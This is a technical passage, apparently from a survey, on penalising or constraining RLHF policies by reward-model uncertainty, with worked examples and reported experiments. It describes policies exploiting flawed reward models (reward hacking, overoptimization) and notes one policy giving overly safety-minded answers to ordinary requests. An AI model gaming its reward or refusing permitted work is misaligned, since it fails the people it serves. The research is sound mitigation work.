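The scores for A are far from normal, with four at 4 and one at −1. At β = 1 the Gaussian version is too lenient, because the variance doesn't capture the fact that A's whole downside comes from one very low score. At β = 0.25 it gives −5, although no model scored A below −1. Hahami and colleagues find the same failure in an illustration with ten models, two of which flag a suspect response. They still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because anything beyond the variance is hard to estimate from a few scores. The exact formula is biased towards leniency in small samples, and at small β a single very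 low score dominates it. Both versions use the same scores and take almost no computation, so developers can check whether the Gaussian result is below every member's score, and distrust it if so.

With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the optimal policy for the mean reward chooses A 73 percent of the time. The optimal policy chooses B 73 percent of the time under the Gaussian penalty and 80 percent of the time under the exact penalty.

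### What the derivation leaves to choice

The formula removes λ as a free setting only if β has the same value in the contest as in the policy's training objective. In the training objective, β weights the penalty for moving the policy away from the reference policy. In the contest, it weights the adversary's penalty for moving the belief away from p. Hahami and colleagues set the two weights equal for simplicity and say they need not be equal. If the adversary's weight is cβ, the Gaussian penalty becomes σ²/(2cβ), and c is as free as λ was.

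If an adversary can shift the reward belief by at most a fixed KL divergence, instead of being penalised for each unit, the worst case subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. For a normal belief with standard deviation σ, lowering the mean by δ requires a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²). A limit of ρ therefore allows a reduction of up to δ = σ√(2ρ), so the penalised reward is a lower confidence bound, k = √(2ρ) standard deviations below the mean. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this form for reward models with a linear last layer. It takes the lowest reward over a confidence set of possible weights, which equals the score minus a multiple of a norm that grows in directions the fine-tuned model's responses rarely cover.

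In either version, the adversary handles each response separately, so it can use a different belief for A than for B, even though a single reward function must score both and its errors on them may be correlated.

The same setup also has a Bayesian reading in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. It treats exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal", after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. The policy is then the distribution of responses given that they are optimal. Averaging over the belief p gives an effective reward of +β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. For a normal belief it is μ + σ²/(2β). At β = 1, response A scores 3.78, so the policy prefers it more strongly than if its reward were known to be 3. Mathematically, this replaces the adversary with a helper that shifts the belief towards high rewards, with a penalty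 for the shift.

Hahami and colleagues describe this as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under that definition of optimality, when robustness is not a concern. Maximising expected reward uses neither definition and gives the plain mean. The same belief can therefore support a bonus, a penalty or no adjustment, so the choice has to be based on what is known about the reward model's errors and how much harm bad results would do.

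### The 2023 ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of these penalties in RLHF for language models. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges as the true standard. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data they reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, changing only the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Most of their results use reward models with 44 million parameters.

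The best-of-n experiments drew up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With clean labels, selecting by the mean, the minimum or UWO raised the final true score by up to about 30 percent over the average single model, and averaging alone prevented most of the damage from overoptimisation. With noisy labels the gain reached about 75 percent, but selection by the mean eventually overoptimised, while the minimum and UWO with λ = 0.5 did not.

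They also trained policies for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Without a KL penalty, UWO and the minimum reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the true score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the true score considerably. Unlike a KL penalty, an uncertainty penalty lets the policy move far from its starting point wherever the reward models agree, so a much weaker KL penalty is enough to prevent the remaining overoptimization.

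Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the ensemble disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when they trained on the mean, but only about 20 percent under UWO with λ = 0.1. The growth under the mean shows that optimisation moved the policy towards responses the ensemble members disagreed on. The low growth under UWO is weaker evidence of success, because UWO rewards the policy for reducing that variance. The gains in the true score are more informative, though that score came from a larger reward model rather than human judges. The five ensemble members also differed less than separately pretrained models would.

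### Tests of penalised rewards in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments support the general approach but are less favourable to simple ensembles. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used ensembles of four reward models as baselines. The reward models had 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and scores from an 8-billion-parameter model were treated as the true reward. Most of their baselines still overoptimised. The researchers think the ensembles did poorly because their members overestimated the same unfamiliar responses, which become more common as training proceeds.

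They sorted the policy's responses by whether each one contained any token that was implausible in its position, given the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the larger model on 75.9 percent of pairs without such tokens, but agreement fell to 58.1 percent on pairs with them, not far above chance. A penalty helps only if disagreement rises along with these errors.

Dai and colleagues also object that a penalty changes the scores of familiar responses, where the reward model was already reliable. Sun and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy of this kind on RewardBench, where an ensemble of five was 84.8 percent accurate with the mean, 84.0 percent with UWO and 82.4 percent with the minimum. A single reward model scored 82.9 percent, so taking the minimum removed the ensemble's advantage. RewardBench tests ordinary comparisons, though, and the losses may be worth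 accepting if the penalty prevents larger errors later in training.

Sun and colleagues then trained policies with their probabilistic reward model, PURM. The penalised reward is r − λ·u, where u is their overlap measure, not a variance. With a standard reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then declined. With PURM, it kept improving for longer and reached a higher maximum than with any other reward model they tested. The policy trained on the standard model also gave excessively safety-minded answers to ordinary requests, while the PURM policy answered them normally.

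Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the result to the penalty. First, Sun and colleagues took λ = 0.5 for their UWO baseline from Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were far smaller. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, so this value may have made the penalty too strong or too weak for the new models. Second, the overlap measure rates a response as less uncertain when it scores far above the rest, so an exploit with an inflated score could also receive a smaller penalty.

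In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested an uncertainty penalty on school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and used its squared prediction error as the uncertainty to subtract from the reward. The error should be large on atypical responses, since the network has not learned to predict their features. They called the resulting score a lower confidence bound, although they did not state a probability for it. A 3-billion-parameter language model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and they selected the answer with the highest score.

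With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512. Yu and colleagues also varied the penalty's share of the score, after putting reward and uncertainty on the same scale.

| Share of the score given to the penalty | Accuracy with 512 answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (reward model only) | 71.2% |
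| 0.2 | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 79.8% |

A small penalty made little difference, and the best result came from weighting the penalty four times as heavily as the reward. Using the penalty alone lowered the score by only about one point. On harder mathematics and on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the penalty alone did better than the combination. For the mixed set, accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7 percent with the reward model alone, 11.0 percent with both and 22.1 percent with the penalty alone. This suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding unusual answers, which are often wrong, and that the reward model added little on these tasks. The results are good evidence that the penalty prevents overoptimization, but weaker evidence that it measures doubt about what people want.

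Other ways of using uncertainty have since outperformed UWO in direct comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) included UWO among its baselines on summarisation and instruction following. The paper's own method, which gives less weight to policy updates that small changes in the reward model could reverse, had the highest win rate in most settings. Outside language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6 percent fewer reward-hacking incidents in small grid worlds. Its method discounts rewards where value estimates disagree and where simulated annotators disagree, so part of the discount reflects differences of opinion that more data would not remove.

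### Choosing the variance weight

The equal-coefficient rule λ = 1/(2β) is a poor starting point when β is small. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, it gives λ = 50, which is 500 times the λ = 0.1 in the PPO runs where they tracked the variance. At λ = 50, Response A would score −197. Their results varied little across most reasonable values of λ, so a coarse search is practical, but its range has to be chosen for the particular reward model.

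A developer can find that range by asking how much mean reward a given amount of disagreement is worth. For two responses, the choice flips at

λ = (μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_A² − σ_B²),

which is 1/3.98 in the example. Computing this ratio for many pairs of sampled responses, where the one with the higher mean also has the higher variance, shows which values of λ would reverse few of the choices and which would reverse nearly all of them. People can then judge some of the pairs near the boundary. If they usually prefer the response with the higher mean, λ should be lower.

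The final choice of λ requires training policies at several values, including zero, and collecting fresh human judgments of their outputs. Penalised scores aren't comparable across these policies, because each λ defines a different score. It also helps to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. A strong penalty can slow training, and a policy that has moved less will show less overoptimization even if the uncertainty estimate is poor. A run with λ = 0 and a larger KL coefficient tests whether the smaller movement alone explains the reduction.

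If λ is too low, the ensemble's variance on the policy's outputs keeps rising during training, as it did when Coste and colleagues trained on the mean. The mean score also keeps rising after human ratings have levelled off or begun to fall. If human ratings fall while the variance stays flat, a larger λ is unlikely to help, because the reward models are probably making the same error.

If λ is too high, the mean reward barely improves, and the policy stays close to the reference policy or drifts towards bland responses on which every model agrees. Human ratings then fall below those of a policy trained with a weaker penalty. Another sign that λ is too high is that many responses have penalised scores below the lowest member's score. Under UWO this happens when λσ² exceeds the gap between the mean and the minimum, which starts at λ = 1 for response A and at λ = 10 for response B. The penalty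 is then harsher than taking the minimum, and no weighting of the five models' scores could justify it.

### Disagreement between objectives

Some methods penalise the variance between different rewards, which does not measure uncertainty. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra) trains language models on several rewards at once, such as separate scores for correctness, safety and formatting. Averaging these scores lets a very high score on one objective hide a serious failure on another. RVPO instead combines them with a soft minimum, which acts as a smooth penalty on their variance. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 0.261, compared with 0.215 for GDPO, an existing method for training on several rewards.

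The soft minimum has the same form as the adversary's formula, but its inputs mean something different. Suppose the five scores for response A measured accuracy, clarity, tone, brevity and safety. The −1 would then mean that A is unsafe, and everyone could be certain of it. Collecting more human judgments or asking the user a question would not reduce the variance. We would penalise A because good prose does not make up for unsafe advice.

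When the five scores come from five models of the same reward, at most one of A's two values can be right, and more judgments could show which. A system with several objectives and an ensemble for each should therefore measure disagreement within each objective before combining the objectives. A single variance over all the scores would mix failures people have already identified with doubts they could still resolve.

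## Weighting updates and constraining the policy by uncertainty

The uncertainty in a response's score depends on the chosen zero point, so subtracting that uncertainty from the score can favour different responses under different zero points. In the running example, the penalty favours B if developers measure every score from response C. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and developers instead measure scores from the average of the two, A and B both have a variance of 0.905. The penalty then subtracts the same amount from each, and A stays ahead.

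A penalty can also reverse a choice even when no model scores the other response higher. Suppose response D scores 5 with Models 1 to 4 and −1 with Model 5. No model scores D below A, and four score it higher. But D's variance is 5.76 and A's is 4, so a mean-minus-variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives D a score of 0.92 and A a score of 1. Most of D's uncertainty is shared with A and doesn't affect which is better.

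### The variance of the policy's gain

What matters for training is uncertainty about how much the new policy gains over the reference policy. For a single prompt, let d be the list of changes in the response probabilities and r̄ the list of mean rewards. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the rewards, which has each response's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The gain then has

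mean r̄ · d and variance dᵀΣd.

Probabilities sum to one, so the entries of d sum to zero. Adding a constant to all of one model's scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change that model's estimate of the gain, so the variance no longer depends on the zero point of each model's scores.

In the running example, A and B have variances of 4 and 0.02 and a covariance of 0.2. Moving a share δ of the probability from B to A has a mean gain of δ and a variance of (4 + 0.02 − 2 × 0.2)δ² = 3.62δ². If the gain is normally distributed, the move is a loss with probability 0.30. Counting models instead gives a probability of 0.2, because only one of the five, Model 5, scores B higher than A. Neither probability depends on δ, so a small step towards A is as likely to be a mistake as a large one, but it loses less reward if it is. Moving the same share from A to D has a variance of 0.16δ² and is not a loss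 under any of the five models.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much of the variance in reward scores remains when one response's score is subtracted from another's. They trained ten scoring heads on one frozen language model and tested them on RewardBench, with scores on a scale of 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the preferred response's score had an average variance of 4.71 across the heads, but the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores had a variance of only 0.09. On chat questions, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. The heads shared all their embeddings, so separately trained models might disagree more about the gaps.

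### A constraint shaped by the covariance

For a small change d in the response probabilities, the KL divergence from the reference policy is about half the sum of d²/π_ref over the responses, so it does not depend on how uncertain their rewards are. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) instead maximises the estimated reward subject to dᵀΣd ≤ ε, where Σ is the covariance of the reward estimates. The policy can then move further where the reward estimates are more reliable.

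With only two responses, every constraint of this kind gives the same direction, because probability can only move from one to the other. The directions differ once C is available. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability. A small step under an unweighted constraint on the sum of d² takes probability from C and gives 80 percent of it to A and 20 percent to B. Model 5 would score that step as a loss. A small step under the covariance constraint moves probability only to B, with about 95 percent of it coming from C and 5 percent from A, and all five models score that step as an improvement.

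Banerjee and colleagues prove that the covariance constraint minimises the probability of ending up no better than the reference policy. They assume that the fitted rewards R equal the true rewards r\* plus normal noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. Their 2025 theorem required independent noise for each response, while the 2026 revision of the earlier paper allows any covariance. The proof considers constraints dᵀHd ≤ ε for every suitable matrix H:

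1. A small step under such a constraint is proportional to H⁻¹(R − c), where c is a constant for each prompt that makes the changes sum to zero.
2. The true gain from that step has the same sign as R · v, where v is the direction the step would take if the reward model were exactly right.
3. R · v is normally distributed, so the probability of a loss is Φ(−r\*·v/√(vᵀΣv)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.
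4. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is largest when v is proportional to Σ⁻¹(r\* − c), which is the direction that H = Σ produces.

The theorem covers only steps small enough that no response's probability reaches zero. It also assumes that the noise has mean zero, which excludes errors that all the reward models share. Its objective is to minimise the chance of a loss, so a trivial loss counts as much as a disastrous one.

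A three-response simulation illustrates the effect. The response with the lowest true reward also has by far the noisiest estimate, so it often looks best. Banerjee and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of estimates and optimised a policy on each, starting from equal probabilities. The policy ended up worse than it started 39 percent of the time without variance information and 0.15 percent of the time with it. (A share of 0.15 percent is impossible in 1,000 draws, so the second figure probably comes from a fitted curve.)

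Larger simulations, with 50 to 1,000 responses, showed smaller effects. The covariance constraint had a 5 to 7 percent risk of a loss, against 16 to 19 percent without weighting. Subtracting variance gave no improvement at λ = 0.1 and usually raised the risk substantially at λ = 1. The simulations drew variances at random, so uncertain responses were presumably as likely to be good as any others, which puts a variance penalty at a disadvantage. The covariance constraint's advantage disappeared when all responses had equal variances. It also depended on estimating the variances well. In one setting, the risk was 3.4 percent without weighting, 2.3 percent with variances estimated from five ensemble members, and 5.2 percent with three.

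### From the theorem to language models

A covariance matrix over every possible text is too large to compute, so the 2025 paper multiplies the KL term for each response by that response's reward variance σ². It gives the optimal policy as π_ref · exp(R/(βσ²)), normalised, but this formula can't be right when σ² differs between responses, because subtracting the same amount from every reward can change the policy's choice without changing how the rewards compare. With β = 1, the exponents are 0.75 for A and 100 for B, so the policy chooses B. After subtracting 5 from every reward, the exponents are −0.5 and −150, so the policy chooses A. Solving the constrained problem gives the exponent (R − c)/(βσ²) instead, where c is chosen for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one.

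Banerjee and colleagues tested this weighting on seven pairings of a language model with a source of rewards. For each pairing, they trained 80 policies with the weighting and 80 without. The share of policies that scored below the reference policy fell in every pairing, from 29 to 5 percent for GPT-2 and from 48 to 41 percent in the weakest case. Average true rewards were about the same with and without the weighting. In six of the pairings, though, the uncertainty estimate was correct by design, because a language model gave each response a range of scores, the training reward was drawn at random from that range, and the true reward was its midpoint. The unweighted runs also used a KL coefficient of 1, while the weighted runs used σ², so the weighted runs may have benefited from a stronger KL penalty overall.

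The 2026 revision introduces Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), which keeps the ordinary KL constraint and changes the reward to

S = (R − c)/σ².

Here c is the average reward for the prompt, with each response weighted by 1/σ². RAPO ignores covariances between responses, so developers again have to measure scores against a common reference response before computing σ².

Banerjee and colleagues compared RAPO with ordinary PPO and with UWO at λ = 0.1. They used 20 scoring heads on a 1-billion-parameter language model and treated a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, as the ground truth. The table gives the probability that a trained policy did worse than the reference policy, for three of the five movement limits they tested.

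| Language model | Limit on movement | PPO | UWO | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.5 | 15.5% | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 20.2% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8 | 37.8% | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5 | 27.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 47.2% | 46.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 64.3% | 62.3% | 4.7% |

The comparison at equal limits makes it unlikely that RAPO did better only because its policy moved less. But the scoring heads predicted only 58.6 percent of held-out human preferences, so these results come from an unusually unreliable reward. The researchers also took λ = 0.1 from Coste and colleagues without retuning it. The figures measure how often policies got worse, not how much they gained, so a cautious method could look good while improving very little.

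### One worst case for the whole policy

An older approach limits the policy's loss under the worst plausible reward function. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, call their version AdvPO. They keep the reward model's embeddings fixed and consider every set of final-layer weights within a confidence region around the fitted ones. The policy maximises its gain over a set of reference responses under the least favourable weights in that region. This worst-case gain has a simple form:

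estimated gain − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses, M summarises the embeddings in the comparison data, and b sets the size of the confidence region. The formula is a lower confidence bound on the policy's overall gain, whereas the earlier penalties bound each response separately.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response separately, because a single reward function has to score every response. In practice, AdvPO subtracts b · zᵀM⁻¹g/√(gᵀM⁻¹g) from the score of a response with embedding z. This lowers the reward of responses that add to the policy's overall shift in an uncertain direction and raises the reward of those that offset it.

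In the running example, a lower bound set k standard deviations below the mean values a move from B to A at δ − 1.90kδ, which is negative for any k above 0.53. Moving from A to B is even worse because the mean gain is negative. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the policy therefore stays at the reference when k is above 0.53. With C also available and k = 1, the policy moves nearly all of C's probability to B and leaves A's almost unchanged. A bound on the policy's gain makes the reference policy the safe option, whereas a penalty on each response favours the response with the least variance.

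AdvPO's measure of uncertainty has two weaknesses. First, M adds up the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences between compared responses. If both responses in many pairs are lists, lists get low uncertainty even though no comparison tested whether people like them. Second, g is an average over all prompts, so a policy that adds lists on some prompts and removes them on others could keep g near zero and avoid the penalty, even though one group of users would be worse off.

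People and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies. On summarisation, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO 75 to 18 percent, with the rest ties. It also beat a method that penalised each response using the same uncertainty estimate, 67 to 30 percent. Much of AdvPO's advantage came from the reference responses, which were good summaries. AdvPO beat a version of itself without them 74 to 17 percent, and its lead over PPO narrowed to 55 to 39 percent when PPO also used them. On a noisier set of assistant conversations, AdvPO beat ordinary PPO 31 to 20 percent.

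### Pessimistic methods from 2025 and 2026

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how far a response lies from what the model typically produced before reinforcement learning. Its reward model compresses each response into a small representation that should keep only what predicts human preference. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model appeared as outliers in this representation, and the method penalises outliers during training. Developers can also monitor the share of outliers during a run as a warning sign. However, this share measures unfamiliarity, so an unusually good response can also count as an outlier.

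Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so a pessimistic version has to estimate uncertainty from the policies themselves. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using low-rank adapters on a shared language model. The combined policy, PEPO, gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any member policy gives it, after correcting for each member's baseline. To sample from PEPO, the system draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value divided by that member's own, repeating this until it accepts a response.

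Suppose five such policies correspond to the five reward models, with β = 1, equal reference probabilities and no baseline correction. Across the five policies, the lowest probability for A is 0.057, from Model 5's policy, and the lowest for B is 0.109, from Model 4's. After normalisation, PEPO chooses B 66 percent of the time. The two values sum to 0.166, so the system needs about six draws for each answer. Disagreement therefore makes PEPO slower as well as more cautious. All the members also have to remain available after training. A faster version combines the members' probabilities one token at a time, but it only approximates the combined policy.

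PEPO's guarantee compares it with any policy whose responses the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. Ordinary direct preference optimization lacks such a guarantee, because one overrated response outside the data can distort the policy it trains. Earlier pessimistic variants had similar guarantees but required some information about where the responses in the data came from, which developers often lack, for example when the responses came from another company's model. The proof for PEPO assumes a finite table of prompts and responses, so it does not directly apply to neural networks that generalise between them.

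### Weighting the updates

Developers can also leave the reward and the constraint alone and reduce the influence of uncertain samples. The effect depends on whether the weight varies between prompts or between responses to the same prompt. If a weight w(x) multiplies the reward for prompt x but not the KL term, the optimal policy is

π_ref(y|x) · exp(w(x) · r(x, y)/β), normalised.

This is the same as using a KL coefficient of β/w(x). The weight does not change which response has the highest reward, but it keeps the policy closer to the reference policy on uncertain prompts. With β = 0.5 and a weight of 0.25, the probability of A falls from 88 to 62 percent. If the weight multiplies the KL term as well, it cancels, and the optimal policy for each prompt does not change. The weight then affects only how quickly training improves the policy on each prompt, and which prompts a policy with limited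 capacity performs best on.

A weight that varies by response can change which response ranks first. If A scores 3 with a weight of 0.2 and B scores 2 with a weight of 1, weighting puts B ahead. But the result again depends on the zero point, since subtracting 3 from both scores before weighting them would keep A ahead. Most training algorithms avoid this by weighting the advantage, which is a response's reward relative to a baseline. A positive weight can't change an advantage's sign, so it can reorder the responses above the baseline but can't move any below it.

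UARM, the quantile-based method of Pan and colleagues, applies such weights in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and uses (rᵢ − μ)/s as the advantage of response i, where μ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. UARM converts the width of each response's prediction interval into a noise variance nᵢ². It then subtracts the average noise variance from s² to estimate the variance v of the true rewards, and changes the advantage to

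v/(v + nᵢ²) · (rᵢ − μ)/√v.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, while a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20. The group mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the long one +1.66. If the long answer has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, UARM lowers the long answer's advantage to about 0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's to about −0.22. The good answer's advantage falls because the long answer still inflates the mean, and dividing by the smaller √v magnifies the good answer's shortfall. Giving uncertain responses less weight in the mean as well would fix this.

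With the ensemble's variances as the noise, the same formula applied to A, B and C gives B an advantage of 0.66 and A 0.15, whereas ordinary GRPO gives B 0.27 and A 1.07. But as C becomes rare, the group mean rises above B's score, so B's advantage turns negative while A's stays positive. Without a KL penalty, the weighting would slow the policy's move to A but would not prevent it.

The conversion from interval width to noise also looks wrong. For a normal distribution, the width of a 90 percent interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations, but UARM divides the width by only 1.645, which makes the noise variance four times too large. When the average noise exceeds the group's variance, v falls almost to zero and the group barely affects training. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments test only how well it predicts ratings. Pan and colleagues leave tests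 in policy training to future work.

### Expected return against the worst reward functions

Work in robotics offers a more direct way to limit the policy's losses under particular reward functions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced BROIL, which starts from a set of reward functions that fit a person's demonstrations. Let V(π, r) be the policy's expected return if r is the true reward function. BROIL maximises

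m · E[V(π, r)] + (1 − m) · CVaR[V(π, r)],

where m is between 0 and 1. At m = 1 only the mean reward matters, and at m = 0 only the worst fraction of reward functions does. If CVaR covers the worst fifth and scores are relative to C, the running example switches from A to B when m falls below 0.74.

A policy's return is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and CVaR over the worst fraction q equals the maximum over t of t − E[max(0, t − V)]/q. The problem is therefore a linear program, which a laptop solved for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

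Brown and colleagues first applied it to a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as a machine ages. The policy never replaced parts at m = 1, while at m = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values of m greatly reduced the worst losses and only slightly lowered expected return.

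A second experiment shows that it matters what the return is measured against. In a grid of red and white squares, one demonstration kept to white squares but did not cover a corner from which the shortest way out crossed red ones. The policy that maximised CVaR of the return took a shortcut across a red square, because some plausible reward functions heavily penalised white squares too. Brown and colleagues then subtracted the demonstrator's return from the policy's return under the same reward function, and maximising CVaR of that difference produced a policy that avoided red entirely. In the running example, with a reference policy split evenly between A and B, this version stays at the reference policy when m falls below 0.74 instead of switching to B.

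Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to continuous control with PG-BROIL, which needs only sampled behaviour and no model of the environment. At each step it runs the current policy, scores the resulting behaviour under every candidate reward function, and gives extra weight in the policy update to the functions under which the policy does worst. With m = 0.5 and CVaR over the worst fifth, Model 5's weight in the running example rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and each other model's falls to 0.1. Under these weights A scores 1.0 and B scores 1.9, so the update favours B. Using several reward functions requires more scoring but no additional sampled behaviour.

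In one test, a robot could cross a grey area that was slightly beneficial on average but had a 5 percent chance of being very harmful. The robot drove straight across at high m and went around at low m. At m = 0, training became unstable, and the policy did worse than the one at m = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR.

PG-BROIL also did well when the reward functions came from a few human preferences. After three comparisons about collecting rubbish, its policy picked up 8.4 pieces per episode, while a policy trained on the mean reward picked up 1.6. The mean reward gave staying in the permitted area about as much weight as collecting rubbish, which gave that policy little incentive to collect any. In an Atari boxing game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, and no other method scored above 1.7. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best value of m in each task (0.8 and 0.3), so a developer choosing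 m in advance might do less well. Each task also had only one true reward function, and a cautious policy can beat the mean-reward policy under that function without doing better on average over all the plausible ones.

### Choosing between subtraction, weighting and constraint

The table shows that the methods move the policy differently even on the running example, ignoring the KL penalty except for the prompt weight.

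| Method | Only A and B, equally likely at first | A, B and C, equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | Towards A | Towards A |
| Variance subtracted (λ = 0.5, scores relative to C) | Towards B | Towards B |
| Weight on the prompt | Towards A, but less far | Towards A, but less far |
| Weight on each response, as in UARM | Towards A, very slowly | Mostly towards B at first |
| Covariance constraint, small step | Towards A | From C to B |
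| Lower bound on the policy's gain (k = 1) | No change | From C to B |

The choice of method should depend first on what the uncertainty estimate can distinguish. If it only separates hard prompts from easy ones, it justifies at most a larger KL coefficient on the hard prompts. If it also reliably ranks responses to the same prompt by uncertainty, the choice depends on what the policy should do when the reward is uncertain.

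Subtraction is suitable when each prompt has a response whose value is well known, such as the kind of plain answer that people have judged many times. That response provides the zero point, and the policy can fall back on it or on other responses that the reward models score consistently.

A covariance constraint or a lower bound on the gain is better when the reference policy is already acceptable and the main concern is making it worse. These methods work best with every ensemble member's score for each response, because variances alone do not show which errors the responses share. The simulations of Banerjee and colleagues suggest using at least five ensemble members. Developers should check the gain separately for important groups of prompts, since an average over all prompts can hide losses in some groups.

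Response weights limit the damage from an occasional extreme score, but they protect poorly against scoring errors on a response that the policy samples repeatedly, because many small updates in the wrong direction add up.

CVaR is the natural choice when developers can list the plausible reward functions and a bad result under any of them would be serious. They can start at m = 1 and lower it in steps, recording the expected return and the CVaR each time, and stop when the added protection no longer justifies the loss in expected return.

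## Deciding when to act, ask or abstain

The methods so far change which response a policy prefers, but the policy still has to give one. An agent may also be able to abstain or ask a person a question. Abstaining declines the task for a fixed reward and provides no information, while asking incurs a penalty but provides information about the desired outcome. The risk of a bad result can justify abstaining, but asking is worthwhile only if the answer might change what the agent does next.

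### Two reasons to hold back

Suppose the agent in the running example can abstain for a payoff of v. An agent that maximises the mean reward values A at 3 and B at 2, so it abstains only if v exceeds 3. An agent that uses the mean minus 0.5 times the variance values A at 1 and B at 1.99, so it abstains once v exceeds 1.99. When v is between 1.99 and 3, only the second agent abstains. It gives up 3 − v of expected reward per decision, which is worthwhile only if bad results deserve extra weight.

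Now suppose the agent can ask a question whose answer reveals which model is right. With probability 0.8 the answer points to one of Models 1 to 4, and the agent chooses A and earns 4. With probability 0.2 it points to Model 5, and the agent chooses B and earns 1.8. The expected result is 3.56, compared with 3 for acting at once, so even a risk-neutral agent should ask any question that costs less than 0.56. (Waiting in the off-switch game was worth only 3.2, because a person who rejected A left the robot with 0 instead of B.)

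The general formula for the value of information comes from the decision theory of the 1960s. For a question q with possible answers y, it is

VOI(q) = E_y[max_a E(r(a) | y)] − max_a E(r(a)),

where a ranges over the available actions. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. The agent subtracts the cost of each candidate question from its value, asks the question with the highest positive result, and acts if there is none.

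An appendix to *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* explains why this value is never negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. The expected reward of any fixed action is linear in the agent's belief, so the expected reward of the best action is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. The agent's possible beliefs after an answer average out to its current belief. By Jensen's inequality, the best expected reward after an answer is, on average, at least as high as the best expected reward now. The gain is zero if the agent would take the same action whatever the answer.

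### Why a penalised reward cannot price a question

Subtracting 0.5 times the variance reduces the models' ten scores to two numbers, 1 for A and 1.99 for B. An agent that has only these numbers no longer has separate hypotheses that an answer could distinguish. B remains its best option whatever a person replies, so the computed value of asking is zero. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that information has no positive value if the answer does not change the agent's belief, what it has authority to do, or the values of its later actions. If developers added a fixed bonus for asking, useless questions would earn the same bonus as useful ones.

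An agent that keeps all five models can calculate how much asking is worth, but the result depends on its attitude to risk. Asking and then choosing the better response yields 4 under each of the first four models and 1.8 under Model 5. This plan has a mean of 3.56 and a variance of 0.77, so a mean-minus-variance agent scores it at 3.17. That is 1.18 more than B's score, and the agent would give up as much as that in reward for the answer. A worst-case agent would give up nothing, because it judges each plan only by its worst case, and under Model 5 it earns 1.8 from B whether or not it asks.

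| Decision rule | Choice without asking | Abstains if v exceeds | Most it would pay for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | A | 3 | 0.56 |
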